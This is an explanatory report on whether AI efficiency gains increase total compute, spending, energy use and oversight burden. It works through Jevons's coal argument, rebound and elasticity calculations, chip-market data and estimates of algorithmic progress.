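# Do efficiency gains in AI computation increase total compute and the work of oversight?

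## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need less computation, money and energy each year to reach a given result, while the total computation used for AI worldwide has risen steeply. The question is whether the savings cause the growth. Economists have asked the same question about other resources since the nineteenth century. The answer matters to regulators because some of their rules apply only above a set amount of computation, and because more AI may mean more to inspect.

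Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell almost 17% on 27 January 2025, according to Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released models that seemed to rival the best American ones, and it said that training had cost just $5.5 million, as Capital Brief reported. Investors reasoned that if good models took so little computation, companies such as Microsoft and Google would buy fewer chips.

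Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected the reverse. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote in a post that Fortune (2025) reprinted, predicting that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. Kahn's explanation was that running costs had kept large organisations from finding uses of AI that paid for themselves, and that a much cheaper model would make more uses worthwhile. Two days after his post, Nadella told investors to expect "exponentially more demand", according to Microsoft's transcript.

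Economists were less enthusiastic. The paradox holds only where buyers respond strongly to price, and the commentary in the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) called it questionable at best that AI's customers would respond that strongly. It also pointed out how well the argument suits large technology firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expected spending on computation to rise but warned against relying on the Jevons analogy, because markets respond so differently to efficiency gains.

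Reinicke recounts in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* that the feared cuts in data-centre spending never came. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in computing power during 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new capacity was still doubling every nine months in October 2026. Nadella was therefore right about the direction, but it is harder to say whether he was right about the reason. The same difficulty recurs throughout the book he was alluding to.

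### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued in *The Coal Question* that more economical use of a fuel leads, as a rule, to more consumption of it. He feared that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal, and he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to reply, as many of his contemporaries did, that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply.

Jevons reasons that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. Suppose ironmasters find a way to make the same iron with less coal. Their profits rise and attract new capital. Output grows, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before. If each furnace burns half as much, the number of furnaces has to more than double for this to happen. Jevons conceded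 that it might not happen within a single industry, and for that case he made a looser claim, that progress in one trade stimulates most of the others.

Jevons had good evidence on steam engines. Around 1769 an average engine raised 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal; by 1850 the best engines averaged 80 million. Over the same period steam power spread through mines, waterworks and factories. Jevons could also explain why the early engines had not spread. Thomas Savery's pump wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so in total it consumed almost no coal. The engineer James Brindley inspected one of Thomas Newcomen's later engines and concluded that its use could not spread unless it burned less coal. Brindley's conclusion is the strongest part of the case because it addresses what would have happened without the improvement.

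The most striking figures come from the Scottish iron trade. The coal used per ton of iron fell to less than a third, and total coal consumption then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But these figures show only that consumption rose after the efficiency gain. Jevons did not estimate how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces, and a writer he quoted credited the new smelting process with only "some part" of the iron trade's growth.

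Jevons could only infer what would happen in the future. He expected better engines to bring in steam ploughs and displace sailing ships, and held that greater efficiency would keep increasing coal use. He made an exception for households, which burned about a third of the coal, because he thought their savings would mostly last. People who cite him tend to leave this out. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", as quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Britain did not run out of coal, but its output peaked in 1913 and then declined, as APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025) notes.

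### Computation and the two kinds of efficiency

For AI, the resource is computation, which developers and users consume at two stages. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through a model and adjusts the model until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. The unit for both is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

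Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model at about 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's answer at about 10¹⁴. One training run would then take as much computation as a trillion answers, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Total compute means all the FLOP used for AI in a period, for both training and inference. Training includes experiments and abandoned runs, which are a large part of it. At the three developers Ostrovsky charts, the final run accounts for less than a quarter of spending on computation for research and development.

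Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. A model might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful". Providers usually bill by the token, so customers benefit from an efficiency gain through a lower price per token. Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut brings 2% more use, the elasticity is 2.

Two kinds of improvement lower that price. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP a chip delivers per dollar or per joule. Algorithmic efficiency is how few FLOP a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Nadella said that in inference, Microsoft typically got more than twice the performance for its money from each new generation of hardware and, because of better software, more than ten times from each new generation of models.

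Suppose an answer needs 10¹⁴ FLOP. A hardware gain, such as a chip with twice the FLOP per dollar, halves the cost of the answer, which still needs 10¹⁴ FLOP. An algorithmic gain, such as a model that does the same job in a tenth of the steps, lowers the requirement to 10¹³ FLOP and reduces the cost too. Software gains that come from keeping chips busier count as hardware gains here. Confusing the two kinds of gain leads to errors in calculating total compute. A hardware gain saves no FLOP, so any extra use it attracts adds to total compute. After a tenfold algorithmic gain, total compute rises only if use grows more than tenfold.

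### Four totals that can move apart

"AI use is growing" can refer to the number of tasks done, the FLOP performed, the money spent or the energy consumed. These measures can change by very different amounts, as a hypothetical service shows. In its second year, better software cuts the FLOP per task to a tenth, and new chips deliver twice the FLOP per dollar and one and a half times the FLOP per joule. In the table, each total is 100 in the first year, and the number of tasks then grows by three different amounts.

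| Total | First year | Tasks up 5-fold | Tasks up 15-fold | Tasks up 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| FLOP | 100 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Spending | 100 | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| Energy | 100 | 33 | 100 | 200 |

When tasks grow fifteenfold, the service performs 50% more FLOP on a smaller budget and the same electricity, so an official counting FLOP would see an increase that an energy regulator would not.

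The table assumes that tasks stay the same size, but they have been getting larger. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent (carrying out a job in many steps) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If one task in a hundred comes to need a thousand times the energy, the average energy per task rises about elevenfold, which cancels out a tenfold efficiency gain.

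The figures for 2025 show a similar spread. Energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year, by the IEA's account, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before. Major providers reported three times as many active users. Had each user simply gone on making the same requests, the energy for those requests would have fallen by about 70%, so people must have asked for more, or for heavier work, or developers must have trained more. Meanwhile computing capacity tripled on capital spending that grew by only about 70% at the largest cloud companies, as Epoch AI estimates. (Capacity is a ceiling on FLOP, since chips can stand idle.)

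Spending can also diverge from computation for decades. Spending on computers rose as a share of GDP until 2000, when it reached about 1%, while the cost of a calculation fell sharply. After the dot-com crash the share fell, and Epoch AI now puts it at about 0.6%. Calculations kept getting cheaper, so people were almost certainly buying more of them each year with a smaller share of their income. Anyone who says that efficiency raises "AI use" therefore has to say which total they mean.

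### Why growth is not proof

Suppose total compute goes from 100 to 300 while AI becomes much more efficient. To measure the effect of the efficiency gain, an analyst needs the counterfactual, the total compute that would have been used without the gain. If that total would have been 200, the gain raised compute by 100. If it would have been 400, because developers were determined to build certain models at any price, the gain lowered compute by 100. The observed growth is the same in both cases.

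Compute spending rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms improved. This refutes the claim that efficiency must always shrink total spending, but spending might have risen even further without the better algorithms. Epoch AI's essay therefore concludes a little too quickly that the rise directly contradicts the idea that better algorithms reduce spending. The essay is more persuasive when it describes a performance effect, in which efficiency lets each developer reach a higher capability with the same budget, making large training runs more attractive. Efficiency also has an access effect, letting more actors reach a given capability.

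Another cause was that models gained abilities that people wanted and would have paid for even if prices had not fallen. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published a sceptical account of the boom in which the largest firms build data centres mainly to occupy the market before rivals can. On that view, falling prices explain little. But the investment must eventually earn revenue, and it is hard to see how it could at the prices of a few years ago.

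An estimate of the effect of efficiency gains is meaningful only if the analyst specifies which gains are removed in the counterfactual and over what period. If one developer had not made its improvement in a given year, competitors would probably have supplied most of the same service. Without any of the past decade's gains, today's chatbots would, like Savery's steam pump, be too expensive to run and would therefore consume very little.

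The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that is lost because use grows in response to an efficiency gain. Suppose a service would have used 200 units of computation without the gain, and the gain should cut that to 100. If the service ends up using 130, it has lost 30 of the expected 100 units of savings, a rebound of 30%. If it ends up using 220, the rebound is 120%. A rebound above 100% is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox, and means that total use is higher than it would have been without the gain. Rebound is always measured against this counterfactual, so a rise in total use since last year doesn't show how large the rebound was.

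### What oversight has to keep up with

The oversight burden is the staff, money and computation needed to evaluate models, track chips and monitor use to a chosen standard. Much of this work depends on things other than total compute. Testing grows with the number of models that need a test, dealing with companies grows with the number of developers, and watching for misuse grows with the number and variety of uses.

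Tracking chips is the clearest case. By Epoch AI's count, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, while the total multiplied. Epoch AI also calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Inspectors who visited the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* would cover an estimated 44% of global AI compute. If the owners doubled capacity at those sites, the inspectors would have more chips to verify but no more places to visit.

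The use of AI computation is spread far more widely than its ownership. The five AI developers with the most computation probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that much of the rest went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download, and to fields such as robotics and biology. If the cost of training a model with some dangerous ability falls to a tenth, more groups can afford to train one, and each may need oversight even in a year when total compute stays flat. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply to a model or its developer, can miss these groups because the cheaper model may use too little compute to reach it.

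## Calculating when an efficiency gain raises total use

Whether an efficiency gain raises total compute depends on the kind of gain and on how much use grows when the price falls. A short calculation combines the two.

### From a cheaper task to total compute

Suppose a service does one kind of task, always to the same standard. Let a be the algorithmic gain, so that a task needs 1/a of the FLOP it used to, and let h be the hardware gain, so that a dollar buys h times as many FLOP. The cost of a task then falls to 1/(ah) of what it was. If we assume for now that customers get the whole saving and that the price elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, the number of tasks grows by a factor of (ah)^ε.

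Each task takes 1/a as many FLOP, so total FLOP is multiplied by (ah)^ε / a, or a^(ε−1) × h^ε. Each task costs 1/(ah) as much, so spending is multiplied by (ah)^(ε−1).

In the expression for FLOP, a has the exponent ε − 1 and h has the exponent ε. An algorithmic gain therefore raises total FLOP only if ε is greater than 1, which economists call elastic demand. A hardware gain raises total FLOP whenever a lower price attracts any extra use. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives an equivalent break-even for energy. If a gain cuts energy use per task by a fraction η, demand has to grow by η/(1 − η) to cancel the saving. A threefold algorithmic gain cuts the FLOP per task by two-thirds, so the number of tasks has to triple (grow by 200%) to cancel the saving.

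Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. The table uses that figure as one year's algorithmic gain (a = 3) and combines it with chips that deliver 1.4 times the FLOP per dollar (h = 1.4). A task then costs 1/4.2, or about 24%, of its old price. Each entry is the factor by which a total changes.

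| Total | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 2.05 | 4.20 | 8.61 |
| FLOP | 0.68 | 1.40 | 2.87 |
| Spending | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

When ε is 1, customers spend the same amount as before. The algorithmic gain then leaves total FLOP unchanged, and the 40% increase comes entirely from the chips. Total FLOP can also rise when demand is inelastic (ε below 1). With both gains together, total FLOP stays the same when ε is ln a ÷ ln(ah), or 0.77 here. Between 0.77 and 1, total FLOP rises while spending falls.

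Published elasticities for rented cloud computers lie on both sides of that line, from about 0.5 to 1.2. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, surveys these estimates. The uncertainty matters more in longer forecasts. If the gains in the table recurred every year for five years, total FLOP would fall to 15% of the starting level with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise 194-fold with an elasticity of 1.5.

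Energy use equals total FLOP divided by the FLOP that chips perform per joule. If FLOP per joule also improves 1.4-fold, energy use changes by the same factor as spending. If it improves only 1.25-fold and ε is 1, spending stays flat while energy use rises by 12%.

For an algorithmic gain alone, the rebound is (a^ε − 1)/(a − 1). When the gain is very small, this is almost equal to ε, which energy economists commonly use as a shortcut. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, give the example of drivers whose elasticity with respect to fuel cost per kilometre is 0.1. If cars become 10% more efficient, fuel use falls by about 9%, so the rebound is about 10%.

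The shortcut of treating the elasticity as the rebound is inaccurate for efficiency gains as large as AI's. For a threefold algorithmic gain, the rebound is 37% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 210% at an elasticity of 1.5, compared with 50% and 150% under the shortcut. Both methods show backfire, a rise in total use, when the elasticity exceeds 1.

### Other costs and incomplete savings

Computation is rarely the user's only cost. A law firm that uses a model to review contracts also pays lawyers to check the results, and a tenfold fall in the price of tokens doesn't lower their salaries. The provider may also keep part of the saving as profit.

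Let s be computation's share of the user's total cost, and let θ be the fraction of the saving that the provider passes on. A 1% efficiency gain lowers the price of the service by θ% and the user's total cost by θ × s%, which raises use by about θ × s × ε%. The rebound is therefore about θ × s × ε. If the provider passes on 80% of the saving, computation is half of the user's cost and ε is 1.5, the rebound is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5, or 60%, so 40% of the expected saving remains. The same ε would cause backfire if the provider passed on the full saving and computation were the user's only cost. With the values of θ and s in this example, backfire requires an ε above 2.5.

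Large gains lower the rebound further, because the user's other costs do not shrink. In this example, an exact calculation for a threefold algorithmic gain gives a rebound of only 30%. Even free computation would at most halve the user's total cost, which at an elasticity of 1.5 would raise the number of tasks 2.8-fold.

The ε in this formula measures how use responds to the user's total cost. A study that compares token use with token prices instead measures how strongly people respond to token prices given their other costs. Multiplying that figure by s would count the other costs twice and make the rebound look too small.

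*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) includes the same condition in its discussion of organisations that use AI to evaluate work. It predicts that they will buy more evaluation as the price falls, unless complementary costs dominate. Routine checks could multiply while high-stakes or context-dependent evaluations remain scarce. That seems plausible, since someone still has to supply the context and answer for the decision.

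Energy-efficient household equipment often costs more to buy, which weakens the rebound. When Dimitropoulos and Sorrell wrote, a condensing boiler in Britain cost £200–300 more than a conventional one. They single out computing as an exception, because its efficiency gains have long come with cheaper equipment and better service. Their point that time limits the rebound applies more easily to AI, since a cheaper chatbot answer is no quicker to read, just as a cheaper kilometre is no quicker to drive. Agents that work unattended should loosen this limit, though someone may still have to check their output.

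### When chips are scarce

The calculation also assumes that suppliers can provide as much computation as customers want. In a shortage, total compute is whatever the installed chips can deliver, and an efficiency gain cannot change it immediately.

If every chip is already busy when a threefold algorithmic gain arrives, the same chips can do three times as many tasks with the same total FLOP, and the price of a task has to fall until customers want all of them. If ε is 1.5, the price has to fall to 48% of its old level. Selling three times as many tasks at that price raises revenue per chip by 44%, so chip owners can charge more rent. If ε is 0.5, the price has to fall to a ninth of its old level, and revenue per chip falls to a third.

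When chips earn more, companies order more of them, and total FLOP grow as the new chips arrive. If rents eventually return to their old level, total FLOP will have grown 1.73-fold, as the basic formula gives for a threefold algorithmic gain. The chip shortage delays this growth, and in the meantime the efficiency gain raises chip prices. If electricity is scarce rather than chips, more efficient hardware raises total compute sooner, because a site with a fixed power supply can run more FLOP as soon as it installs chips that deliver more FLOP per joule.

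Token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. On Nvidia's results call of 17 November, Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Customers were renewing leases on Nvidia's several-year-old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. The cloud provider Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from October, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

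Investment was growing too. Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly to buy memory over several years. When asked how Nvidia would allocate scarce chips, Kress talked about land, power and buildings, which suggests that chips were not the only bottleneck.

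Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use and therefore demand for computing power. Prices fit that account, since chip rents rose while token prices fell, which the calculation predicts when demand is elastic. But better models would also raise rents by attracting customers who would have paid the old price, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in Kress's explanation. The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Rents could be falling because new chips have arrived, in which case total compute is still growing, or because demand has weakened, in which case orders will probably fall next.

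### Substitutes, complements and saturation

Epoch AI's 2025 essay analyzes the problem across the whole economy using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much buyers switch between AI and other goods when their relative price changes. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else and buyers respond by purchasing 2% more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 2.

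If the elasticity is above 1, AI is a gross substitute for other goods, and buyers switch to it so heavily as it gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises. If the elasticity is below 1, AI is a gross complement and its share falls. When better algorithms are the only change, FLOP and spending move by the same factor, so the same threshold applies to total compute. It does not apply to hardware gains, which can raise FLOP while spending falls.

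In the standard model with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, and a fixed total budget, ε = σ(1 − k) + k, where k is AI's share of spending. Computing hardware's share is about 0.6% of GDP, and at that level the two elasticities are practically equal. If AI's share grew to 60% and σ were 2, ε would be only 1.4, because buyers can't keep shifting money into AI at the same rate once most of their spending already goes to it.

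Epoch AI infers from the rise and fall of computers' share of GDP that σ can change, with computers behaving as a gross substitute until 2000 and as a complement since. It suggests saturation as a reason, just as a second mobile phone is of little use to someone who can only use one at a time. If AI reaches that stage, a method that halves the computation needed to run a model will mainly reduce total computation. The inference from GDP shares is rather loose, because new products and changes in fashion also affect those shares.

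The essay nevertheless predicts that AI will avoid saturation for some time because it could replace human labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the share of computing hardware. If AI could do all human work, employers would have reason to spend much of that money on computation. So the disagreement about efficiency is largely about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AI will stay roughly at the level of a good chatbot should expect efficiency gains to reduce compute spending before long.

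Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that models which reason step by step have no natural saturation point, because more computation keeps improving the results. They also argue that developers would put even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency into deeper reasoning and wider use. By contrast, Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound in household heating to shrink quickly once rooms are warmer than about 22°C, because hardly anyone wants them hotter.

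But demand without a saturation point isn't necessarily elastic. Wiesner and colleagues describe performance as improving with exponential increases in computation. Suppose each doubling of computation improves an answer by the same amount, and a user values each improvement equally. Another unit of computation is then worth half as much to someone who already uses twice as many. When the price halves, this user buys twice as much and spends the same. The elasticity is 1, and an algorithmic gain leaves total FLOP unchanged, even though the user always wants more. Backfire requires either that later improvements be worth more than earlier ones, perhaps because a model becomes reliable enough to do a whole job, or that the lower price bring in new users and new kinds of task.

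### Zhang and Zhang's structural Jevons paradox

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of how cheaper tokens change the tasks themselves. In its "structural Jevons paradox", companies that build applications on other firms' AI models choose how elaborate to make their systems: how many reasoning steps to use, how much context to keep in memory and how many outside tools to call. A more elaborate system does better work but uses more tokens per unit of output. When tokens become cheaper, the best choice shifts towards a more elaborate design.

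When the price of tokens falls, token use therefore rises because companies produce more output and because each unit of output takes more tokens. Zhang and Zhang's condition for the paradox is that the two effects together have an elasticity above 1, which means total spending on tokens rises when the price falls. In their calibration, an elaborate system uses ten times as many tokens as a simple one. If output alone had an elasticity of 0.5, complexity near that elaborate design would have to rise by at least 0.56% for each 1% fall in price to meet the condition.

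This part of the argument explains how demand could be elastic even if the number of customers barely grew, but it doesn't prove that demand is elastic. Under the theorem, spending rises if complexity responds strongly enough, and how strongly it responds still has to be measured.

Zhang and Zhang then halve the token price in a simulation. They report an elasticity of 1.42 and conclude that industry revenue rises. That conclusion depends on how they calculated the elasticity. The formula they print divides the percentage change in tokens by the percentage change in price. By that formula, a 50% price cut would raise token use by 71%. Token use has to double to keep revenue level after such a cut, so revenue would fall by about a seventh.

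With a constant elasticity of 1.42, as in the calculation at the start of this section, token use would grow 2.68-fold and revenue would rise by 34%. Zhang and Zhang call their figure an arc elasticity, which usually means that percentage changes are measured against the midpoint between the old and new values. Token use would then grow 2.80-fold and revenue would rise by 40%. Their conclusion is therefore consistent with these two common definitions of elasticity but not with the formula they print.

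The proposed mechanism fits less well. In the simulation, reasoning depth rises by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%. Token use per unit of output is a linear function of complexity in the model, so it should rise by no more than 45%. If total token use grew 2.68-fold, output must have grown by at least 85%, and ordinary growth in output would account for most of the response. If total token use grew by only 71%, more elaborate systems could account for most of the increase, but then revenue fell. Multiplying the three increases together would give a 2.5-fold rise in tokens per unit of output and support both claims, but Zhang and Zhang set out a different cost function.

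Zhang and Zhang's calibration tables also omit the two parameters that govern how much a company gains from a more elaborate system, so a reader cannot work out the 1.42 independently. In any case, a simulation can show only what its assumptions imply, so theirs does not provide the empirical validation they claim.

### Common errors

In the simulation, Zhang and Zhang count tokens and revenue but draw a conclusion about resource consumption. These totals are easy to confuse, and an analyst needs to know what caused a price cut before converting tokens into FLOP. If better chips halve the price and token use grows 2.68-fold, total FLOP also grow 2.68-fold. If software halves the price by halving the FLOP per token, the same token growth raises total FLOP only 1.34-fold. If token use grows by only 71%, total FLOP fall in the software case.

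Another mistake is to treat the elasticity as fixed over a large fall in price. Hull and Sattath consider a proposal to have cryptocurrency miners perform useful calculations in place of useless ones, which would in effect subsidise the useful kind. They show that total electricity use can rise as a result. In their example, demand follows a straight line, and each cut of 10% of the original price adds 30% of the original demand. The elasticity therefore falls from 3 at the original price to 1.67 when the price has dropped by a sixth, and to 1 when it has dropped by a third.

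The gains in the table cut the price to 24% of its original level. With a constant elasticity of 3, that cut would lead to 74 times as many tasks and nearly 25 times the FLOP. With the straight line, it would lead to 3.3 times as many tasks, 10% more FLOP and 22% less spending. Both forecasts start from the same measured elasticity, and real demand may follow neither. An elasticity estimated from a small price cut is little help in predicting the effect of a fourfold one. *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* (Heun et al., 2025) develops a framework for energy that allows for large price falls and satisfied demand, and work on AI needs something similar.

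Expected use can also lead to efficiency. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that drivers who expect to cover long distances may choose fuel-efficient cars, which makes the efficiency appear to cause the driving. Similarly, a company that expects heavy use of its model has more reason to make it efficient. A simple comparison of efficiency and use would therefore overstate the rebound.

Changes in quality can distort the estimate in either direction. If a provider releases a better model and cuts its price at the same time, some new customers come for the quality, and an analyst who attributes them all to the price cut will overestimate ε. An analyst who counts tasks but ignores how large they have become will underestimate it. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell found this second problem in research on cars, where most studies measured kilometres driven and so missed that some drivers had responded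 to better engines by buying heavier vehicles.

AI users can use an efficiency gain to get better answers from larger models. Suppose a tenfold algorithmic gain leads people to ask for 2.5 times as many answers. An analyst who assumes that the answers are unchanged will calculate that total FLOP fell by 75% and that the rebound was 17%. But if users also moved to a model that does five times as much computation per answer, total FLOP rose by 25% and the rebound was 128%.

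## Measuring AI's efficiency gains and its total compute

The calculation above assumes an algorithmic gain, a hardware gain and a price. Analysts have estimated all three, as well as total compute, but some of these estimates are far better than others. A company's accounts show what it spent on chips. Estimating an algorithmic gain is harder, because it requires working out how much computation last year's methods would have needed to build this year's model, and hardly anyone runs that experiment.

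### Estimating algorithmic gains

In the simplest case, an analyst compares the training compute of two models that reached the same test score a year apart. Real data are messier, and Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways of handling them. One is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it and draw a line through their training compute over time. The other is to fit a statistical model to all the AI models, with test performance depending on both compute and release date. The analyst can then calculate how much extra compute would have improved performance as much as waiting a year.

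Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024, the threefold annual gain used in the previous section. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's review collects later estimates by the same group, by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

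| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Scher's figures of 16 and 60 come from the same set of trend lines, one for each level of capability. A few very steep lines pull the mean up to 60. A trend line based on only a handful of models can easily be that steep. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to an annual gain of 5¹², or about 240 million. Ho discounts such outliers, and Scher expects a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, not 60-fold.

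The studies also measure different things. Scher's subject is catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. A follower can often catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT for 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the computation that went into BERT. Distillation makes each further model cheap and does nothing to reduce the cost of the first one, so an analyst of total compute should not apply a catch-up rate to the largest training runs. (Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.)

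Another weakness is that one of Ho's own papers assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given moment. Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times lower. Developers also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Ho's guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, seems a fair reading of the evidence, but a low figure is still quite possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers from this a gain of only two- to fivefold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI, cites the full range of 3- to 60-fold.

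### The effect of the chosen performance level

Even with good data, the estimated efficiency gain depends on which level of performance the analyst holds fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) show this in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, using 124 models that label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They measured performance by accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's first label is correct. Their statistical model implies that the compute required to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They then recalculated the halving time at five fixed levels of accuracy. The last column of the table below converts each result into an annual gain.

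| Accuracy held fixed | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

Older designs could reach 60% accuracy with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms save a moderate amount at that level. At 88%, close to the best result of the time, an older design might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so any newer design that reaches that level looks like an enormous improvement. In an earlier study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown held accuracy at the level of AlexNet, a 2012 model that gets about 63% right, and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think the low target partly explains this slow rate.

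The choice of level matters because the rebound effect is measured as a share of the expected saving. If nobody could have afforded the compute to reach 88% with the old methods, nobody would have used the compute that the new methods "save", and a rebound calculated from that saving is meaningless. An analyst should pick a level that people were reaching before the gain, with the amounts of compute they were using then, and repeat the estimate at one or two nearby levels.

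### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that an algorithmic gain is the same multiple for small and large training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests that assumption by training older and newer designs at several sizes. It compares the LSTM, a standard design for text a decade ago, with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 10¹⁵ FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Most of the other innovations in the study saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and their combined gain was less than tenfold.

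The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the large figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the Transformer's gain at only 10- to 50-fold at large scale, although the two figures cover slightly different changes. It agrees that some advances help little, or even hurt, until developers scale them up.

If this is right, part of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress happened because developers were building bigger models. The formula in the previous section describes how efficiency affects total compute, but growth in compute would also produce efficiency gains. A counterfactual that removes the algorithmic gains but keeps the growth in training runs would then be inconsistent. Ho doubts that scale explains all of the progress, because models improved in the year before the review without much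 growth in training compute. Better training data probably explain much of that improvement.

### From training to running a model

A method that reduces the compute needed for training does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for each answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as large an advance as the Transformer on some tests. Ho's review estimates a roughly tenfold gain in training-compute efficiency on certain science and mathematics questions. But the models achieve this by writing many more tokens per answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to inference.

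There is less evidence on inference. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running models on standard tests and finds that the price of achieving a given score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the part due to better algorithms, the study looks only at open models, which many competing companies can host, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about threefold a year.

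*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that result with Epoch AI's threefold gain and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure is for training, *The Price of Progress* covers running costs, and Amodei was guessing. Threefold is still the better estimate of the algorithmic gain for inference. If that gain had been 60-fold a year, with hardware improving as well, the price of a given score would have fallen much faster than five- to tenfold a year, unless providers had kept most of the saving.

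### Hardware per dollar and per joule

Hardware is easier to measure, because chips have specifications and prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an estimate from a single year could easily be far off.

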